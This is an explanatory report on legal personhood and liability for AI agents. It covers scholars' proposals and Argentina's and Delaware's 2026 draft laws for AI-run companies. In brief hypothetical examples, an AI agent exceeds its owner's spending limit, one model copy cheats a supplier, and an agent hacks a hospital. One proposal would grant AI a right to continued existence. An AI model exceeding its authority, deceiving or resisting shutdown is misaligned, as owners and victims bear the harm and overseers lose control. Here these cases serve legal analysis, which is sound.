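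If the agent has partial legal capacity to represent its owner, the ordinary law of representation applies. When the agent exceeds its limit, the owner owes nothing under the contract, not even the first €10,000, unless the owner approves the deal afterwards or had given the seller reason to think the agent's authority was wide enough. If the owner is not bound, the parts have to be returned. A human representative who exceeded the limit would normally have to compensate the seller, but the AI agent has no property, so the seller's claim against it is worthless. German law already produces a similar result with a 16-year-old, who can represent a business but does not usually have to pay for exceeding the authority.

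So partial legal capacity could move the loss from the owner to the seller. Lawmakers could prevent this by adding a rule modeled on *Prokura*, a broad registered authority that German merchants can already grant. A merchant who privately limits this authority cannot rely on those limits against outsiders. An agent with the same kind of authority would bind its owner to the full €60,000, just as a tool would.

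If the agent is an electronic person with its own fund, it buys the parts in its own name. It owes €60,000 and the owner owes nothing. If the fund contains €25,000, the seller is €35,000 short, unless it can take back the parts. Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring an agent to have capital or insurance before it trades. They call this a "digital peculium", after the fund that Roman slaves managed. This requirement would help the seller only if the capital or insurance were large enough for the deal. Ordinary liability insurance would not help much, because it does not usually cover the price of goods the policyholder ordered.

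The owner could have prevented all this more easily than anyone else, by capping the account the agent pays from, and the tool rule gives owners a reason to do that. A supporter of the fund could fairly reply that few people will use agents if one mistake can ruin them, but a worried owner can already form a company to own the agent.

### The charge of incoherence

Alexander and colleagues make the more basic objection that a limited status held by the AI system itself does not make sense. They want the law to be coherent, meaning free of contradictions and arbitrary exceptions. In their account, there are only two ways to be a legal person. The law *creates* juridical persons (which they call "fictional") because they are useful, and it can change their rights or dissolve them. It *recognises* natural persons because of what they already are, and it cannot take away their basic rights.

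They add that a juridical person always acts through people. New Zealand's Whanganui River is a legal person, but on their reading the person is really an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river. This leads to a dilemma for anyone who proposes a limited status:

- If lawmakers pick the system's rights for their own convenience, they have created a juridical person. The people who act for it hold the rights, and the AI system is still a thing.
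- If the system itself is to hold the rights, it must already be the kind of being that can be a person. A statute cannot turn it into one.

Under a hybrid status, rights exist by decree, but the machine itself holds them. Alexander and colleagues compare this to confusing personhood with knighthood, since a monarch can knight only someone who is already a person.

They do not think a company would solve the problem for the most humanlike systems. They give the example of a grandfather with an art supply business. He can run the business because he is already a person, but he is separate from it and would remain a person if a court dissolved it. If lawmakers set up a company around a companion robot, the robot would have no rights in it. The company could not marry the robot's human partner, and a court could abolish the company whenever public policy required.

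Alexander and colleagues would therefore continue to treat today's systems as things in law. For some future systems they tentatively favour "legal identity", the United Nations' term for official recognition as an individual, which usually comes with a birth certificate. An AI system would get an "existence certificate" and basic rights, including a right to continued existence and freedom from slavery. Its makers could still be liable for it, as employers are for employees. Alexander and colleagues accept that this would complicate the recall of a dangerous model, but argue that pausing a system need not violate its rights, since it can be restarted. This argument may be weaker for a system that can never safely be restarted.

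The usual reply is that the law already grants capacities piecemeal. Mocanu cites Germany's unregistered companies and homeowners' associations, and adds that Romanian law gives a company in formation an "anticipatory" capacity to do what is needed to set itself up. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* points out that people acquire different rights at different ages and that clear thresholds keep such arrangements workable.

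These examples show that a short list of rights is not incoherent in itself. But they do not fully answer the objection, because they all involve human beings. A homeowners' association is a group of people, and a minor is a natural person. Alexander and colleagues could accept all of them. They even concede that a juridical person could provide the assets and insurance that supporters of a limited status want, but they reject the idea that the machine itself holds the rights.

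They argue that a juridical person needs people to lend it their will and agency, but an AI agent that negotiates a contract already does what a human representative would do. The law could give effect to the agent's actions without deciding what the agent is. The contradictions they fear come mainly from marriage, inheritance and slavery. Giving an agent the power to buy parts for its owner would cause few of them, and they accept that the strain AI puts on accident law is manageable. Their objection is therefore strong against a status that extends human rights to machines, but fairly weak against partial legal capacity. A bigger problem with partial capacity is that, as the €60,000 order suggests, it may not improve on treating the agent as a tool.

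### Status from relationships

David Gunkel, an American philosopher of technology, questions whether entities should be divided into persons and things at all. The usual method is to find out what properties an entity has, such as consciousness, and then decide how to treat it. Gunkel argues that people disagree about which properties matter and how to define them, and cannot reliably detect them in others. He and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh propose starting from social relationships instead, so that an entity's status depends on how people live with it.

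Leibo and colleagues repeat one of Gunkel's examples. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their bomb-disposal robots names and battlefield promotions, and some risked their lives to protect them. The soldiers knew the robots could not suffer, but on a relational view, the bond could still be a reason to treat the robots as more than equipment.

Alexander and colleagues answer that appealing to relationships does not avoid the choice between two kinds of person. If an entity has to be capable of certain relationships to be a person, then whether it is capable of them is a fact, and people can be wrong about it. If people instead decide to confer the status, they are creating a juridical person, and someone has to act for it. Alexander and colleagues answer Gunkel's three problems by pointing to the 1951 Refugee Convention. Its drafters disagreed deeply about what a refugee was,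 and officials still find it hard to verify a person's fear of persecution, but the definition has been in use for some 75 years.

The comparison with refugees is a good answer to the demand for a perfect definition. The rest of their reply partly assumes what Gunkel disputes, namely that every status must be of one kind or the other. But his view has a practical weakness apart from that dispute. Leibo and colleagues note that designers choose how humanlike an AI system seems, and that companies have commercial reasons to encourage attachment. If attachment could qualify a system for legal protection, the company selling it would have some control over whether it qualified.

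## Draft laws for companies run by AI

In 2026 Argentina and the US state of Delaware drafted laws for companies run by AI systems. The drafts are less ambitious than most of the scholars' designs, because the company would be the legal person and the AI system would only manage it. AI systems already do some of this work. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that an AI agent called Luna has run a small shop in San Francisco since April as an experiment, choosing the stock, setting prices and hiring staff. The draft laws would mainly change who pays when such a business causes harm.

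### Argentina's automated company

On 29 May 2026, the Argentine government sent Congress the *Ley General de Sociedades* (General Companies Law), a bill that would replace a law from 1972. Article 14 covers any company that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human staff for its ordinary operation. Such a company would have to state this in its articles and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It would pay out of its own assets for damage its systems cause.

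The owners would still have to be legal persons, human or juridical, so an AI system could not hold a share. They would have limited liability, even for the company's unpaid wages and taxes. A judge could make them pay if they used the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, but under the bill, judges would have to use this power restrictively. A single-owner company could also own another, so there might be several companies between an injured person and any human being.

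Article 14 does not require a human to supervise the system. The bill is stricter about its other new form, the decentralised autonomous company. Members of such a company hold digital tokens, and its rules run as software on a shared ledger. Only humans could administer and represent the company, and their names would go on the public register. They would be personally liable for deliberate harm, abuse of their powers or breaches of the law. The human promoter who signs the founding document would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations until it was registered. After that, the company would pay from its own assets for any harm the software caused.

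After a Senate hearing in June, Muñoz (2026) reported in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* that the bill had drawn objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, replied that there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe, according to Ybarra (2026) in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*. Even if he is right, his reply does not settle who should pay when these companies cause harm.

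By 20 August, with the bill still in committee, the government had partly given way. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its bloc in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). The concession may be smaller than it sounds, because the responsible person could be another company with no money.

A separate bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, is stricter. The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* would require every automated company to have a responsible human who lives in Argentina. If the post stayed vacant for more than 30 days, owners and administrators who tolerated the vacancy would be personally liable for debts that arose during it. Companies above a certain size or level of risk would also have to buy liability insurance.

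### Delaware's supervised trial

Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in Delaware, including more than two thirds of the Fortune 500, so its company law matters well beyond the state. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, presented the plan with John Nay, chief executive of Norm Ai, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. Norm Ai also leads the public-private partnership working out how industry would take part (Fortune, 2026), so it has a stake in the result.

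Under the Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill of 2 June, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), an "Artificial Intelligence Company", or AIC, would have exactly one owner, called its member. The member could be a human being or a Delaware company or trust, but not another AIC, and would appoint an AI agent as manager. If the company lost its agent, the member would have to appoint another within 30 days and run the business in the meantime. If the member died or went bankrupt and nobody took over, the company would have to close, so an AI agent could not go on running a business that nobody owns.

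AICs would at first exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which officials can waive some rules. Only companies and other entities could apply, not individuals. A committee chaired by the Secretary of State would have to approve each business idea, and each test could last up to 24 months. Applicants would have to swear that they could shut down the agent. During the trial, an AIC could do business only with other entities. This seems to exclude consumers, but an AIC could still injure people it does no business with, such as passers-by.

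The committee would publish a final report, but the records that companies submit would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. This would make it hard for outsiders to check the committee's account of the trial.

The member would generally not owe the AIC's debts if the company was "adequately capitalized" when the harm occurred. Among other things, the company's assets would have to exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it would have to hold at least that amount in cash. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. Even if the company met these requirements, the member would be liable for using it to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or for letting it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose.

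Two other provisions may undo much of this protection. The member must add money whenever the company needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and the company's creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose an AIC with $1 million in assets and no debts causes $5 million in damage. Its liabilities would exceed its assets by $4 million, so on a literal reading the member would have to pay in at least that much. But the draft also says that the company's debts are solely its own. A court might limit the duty to ordinary business losses, but it would be better for the legislature to settle the point, because the answer determines whether the member has limited liability at all. Even on the literal reading, victims could collect only what the member had, and the member might itself be a company with few assets. Applicants have to prove that they have enough capital, but only when they apply.

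Quinn reported that as of 19 November, nobody had introduced the draft in Delaware's legislature. To pass, it would need the votes of three fifths of the members of each house, because it creates an annual tax of $1,000 per company. The law would expire after 36 months unless the legislature extended it.

### Does the AI system get a status?

Neither draft gives the AI system rights of its own. The company would own the property and owe the debts, whereas a Chartered Autonomous Entity would be an AI agent with its own assets. Argentina's automated company is clearly a company under the test of which law applies to matters the draft doesn't cover, because article 14 is part of the general companies law. Delaware's chapter is more self-contained, but the entity it creates is still recognisably a limited liability company with one owner.

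Delaware's draft comes a little closer to recognising the agent. It counts an AI agent as a "person" when the word refers to the manager, and the company's operating agreement would bind the agent. Courts would presume that the agent and the company knew anything the agent could derive from its training, and that the agent intended the consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. This could help a victim of fraud, who usually has to prove what the other side knew.

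But the company would pay any damages, and the member could replace the agent at any time. The agent could not take anyone to court either. Under the June draft, only the member may start a case to enforce the company's rights, although Fortune describes an AIC as able to sue at the agent's direction. The agent would have some duties and no rights, much like the "legal actors" that O'Keefe and his co-authors propose.

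Making a company liable for what an AI system does helps when the system runs as many copies. If 40 copies of a model handle a firm's orders and one of them cheats a supplier, the supplier may be unable to tell which copy did it. To deal with this, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run and humans would own. The supplier would sue the A-corp, regardless of which copy was responsible, and could collect from its assets.

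They also expect A-corps to help sort AI systems into stable units. The systems that control an A-corp's money would have a reason to keep out systems with different goals, which might waste the money or expose it to lawsuits. This is plausible for agents that pursue long-term goals and care about keeping resources, but less so for a tool that starts afresh with each task. The simpler part of the proposal does not depend on this sorting. Similarly, under Delaware's draft, the member could retrain or replace the agent without changing who owes the company's debts.

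An A-corp is most useful when the AI system openly acts for it. If an agent anonymously breaks into a hospital's computers, investigators still have to trace the attack before anyone can sue.

### Thin capital and shared defects

Limited liability encourages people to invest in risky businesses, but it can leave victims bearing part of the loss. Critics of electronic persons had a similar worry. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) presents a more precise economic version by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. Zucca argues that AI companies would make the problem worse because they cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could divide one business among many companies, each with little capital.

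Suppose an AI business has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 million in damage, which is an expected loss of $50,000 a year. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Zucca's paper.

| Arrangement | Most the business can lose | Expected loss it bears | Expected loss left to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited liability, with enough money to pay | $5 million | $50,000 | $0 |
| One company with $1 million | $1 million | $10,000 | $40,000 |
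| Ten companies with $100,000 each, one of which causes the harm | $100,000 | $1,000 | $49,000 |

The owner has invested the same $1 million in the second and third cases. If a safety check costs $3,000 a year and halves the risk, it prevents $25,000 of expected damage and is worth having. The single company would save $5,000, so it would buy the check, but the ten companies together would save only $500, so they would not.

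A minimum capital for each company does not solve this, because only the company that causes the harm has to pay. Zucca proposes adding up liability across all companies under common control. In the example, the victims could then claim against the full $1 million. Delaware's trial would also slow this splitting, since the committee has to approve each business idea. That check would disappear if the state later let anyone register an AIC, as they can an ordinary company.

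The other difficulty is that many AI companies would run on the same model. Insurance works best when accidents are independent. An insurer that covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of an accident per year, can expect about ten claims a year and will seldom see more than 20. If one defect in a shared model causes all the accidents, the average is still ten, but the insurer gets no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other. It would need far more money in reserve because all its policyholders would claim at once.

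Ordinary capital rules can leave this risk uncovered. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. If a shared failure has a 1 in 250 chance of happening in a given year, an insurer can meet that standard without holding any capital for it. Nobody then has much reason to pay to prevent the failure, however large it would be.

Compulsory insurance, as in the Argentine lower-house bill, would still be an improvement. Insurers would pay victims of ordinary accidents and could charge careless companies more. But they would probably exclude or cap losses from a defect shared by many companies, unless the state agreed to cover losses in the worst years.

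The company that develops the model can better prevent such losses because it can fix the defect in every copy. Zucca argues that the developer should bear nearly all the loss that its customers cannot pay, or the full harm from its defects if nobody can observe how much safety work it does. The developer would also have to hold capital to cover this liability. The EU's new product liability rules partly take this approach.

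Full liability might put small developers out of business, including those who release models for free. Zucca also gives little weight to the customers and licences that a careless company could lose. But those losses matter least when the owner can cheaply replace the company, which is the case that worries him.

### Objections to letting AI run companies

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) objects to the liability rules and also argues that Delaware's plan would give an AI agent the rights of a corporation "in practice". It argues that almost any rights for AI would lead to more, until humans lost control. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. They want AI systems to be registered and controlled by natural persons, with decisions that people can read in court.

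This overstates the agent's legal rights, because the member could dismiss the agent and close the company, but it better describes how such a company might work from day to day. The draft defines an AI agent as software that acts without routine human supervision, and a member that is itself a company may have nobody who reads the agent's records. Giving a named human the duty to check them would answer much of the objection. Whether such laws would lead to more rights is harder to assess. Argentina's government moved the other way when it met resistance, but a successful trial in Delaware would create businesses with a reason to lobby for a permanent law.

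The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that AI persons would be much less of a fiction than companies or rivers, because humans make the decisions for a company or a river but an AI system could make its own. He asked what other countries would do if the United States recognised millions of AI systems as persons and they started millions of companies. Delaware's draft would not make AI systems persons in that sense, since each company needs an owner. But other countries would still have to decide whether to admit AI-run companies, and the draft would let the committee negotiate with foreign regulators about this.

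The House oversight committee, chaired by James Comer, a Kentucky Republican, has questioned Delaware's work on companies run by AI, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026).

Supporters answer that the trial is a way to learn about the technology under supervision. State senator Stephanie Hansen said it would put Delaware "ahead of other states", according to Delaware News. Another defender told Spotlight Delaware that the protection for owners is "like any limited liability company". But in an ordinary limited liability company, a human manager who defrauds a customer is usually personally liable, as well as the company, and may go to prison. An AI manager has no money and cannot be imprisoned, so the victim has one fewer party to sue and the law deters fraud less. Delaware's capital rules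 could make up for this, but only if the minimum is high enough.

A 2023 paper in *Science* that Nay co-wrote suggests another reply. According to The Next Web, it argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly stops an AI system from running a company already. If so, rejecting the draft would not prevent AI-run companies, and they would operate without its rules on logs and capital. This is a good argument for regulating these companies, but it does not show that their owners need a new liability shield.

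### Laws that refuse personhood

Several American states have pre-emptively barred legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah in 2024 barred its government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states with such prohibitions by 2026.

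These laws would probably not stop an AIC from doing business, because the legal person is the company, not the AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 targeted such companies more directly. It would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. That would rule out the AI manager that Delaware's plan depends on, but people could still use AI for advice.

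In 2017 Estonian officials discussed something closer to a third category, a "robot-agent" with a status between that of a legal person and that of someone's property. In 2019 the government's expert group on AI decided against a fundamental change. It reasoned that AI systems are tools that carry out human intentions, so the law should attribute what they do to the public body or private party that uses them.
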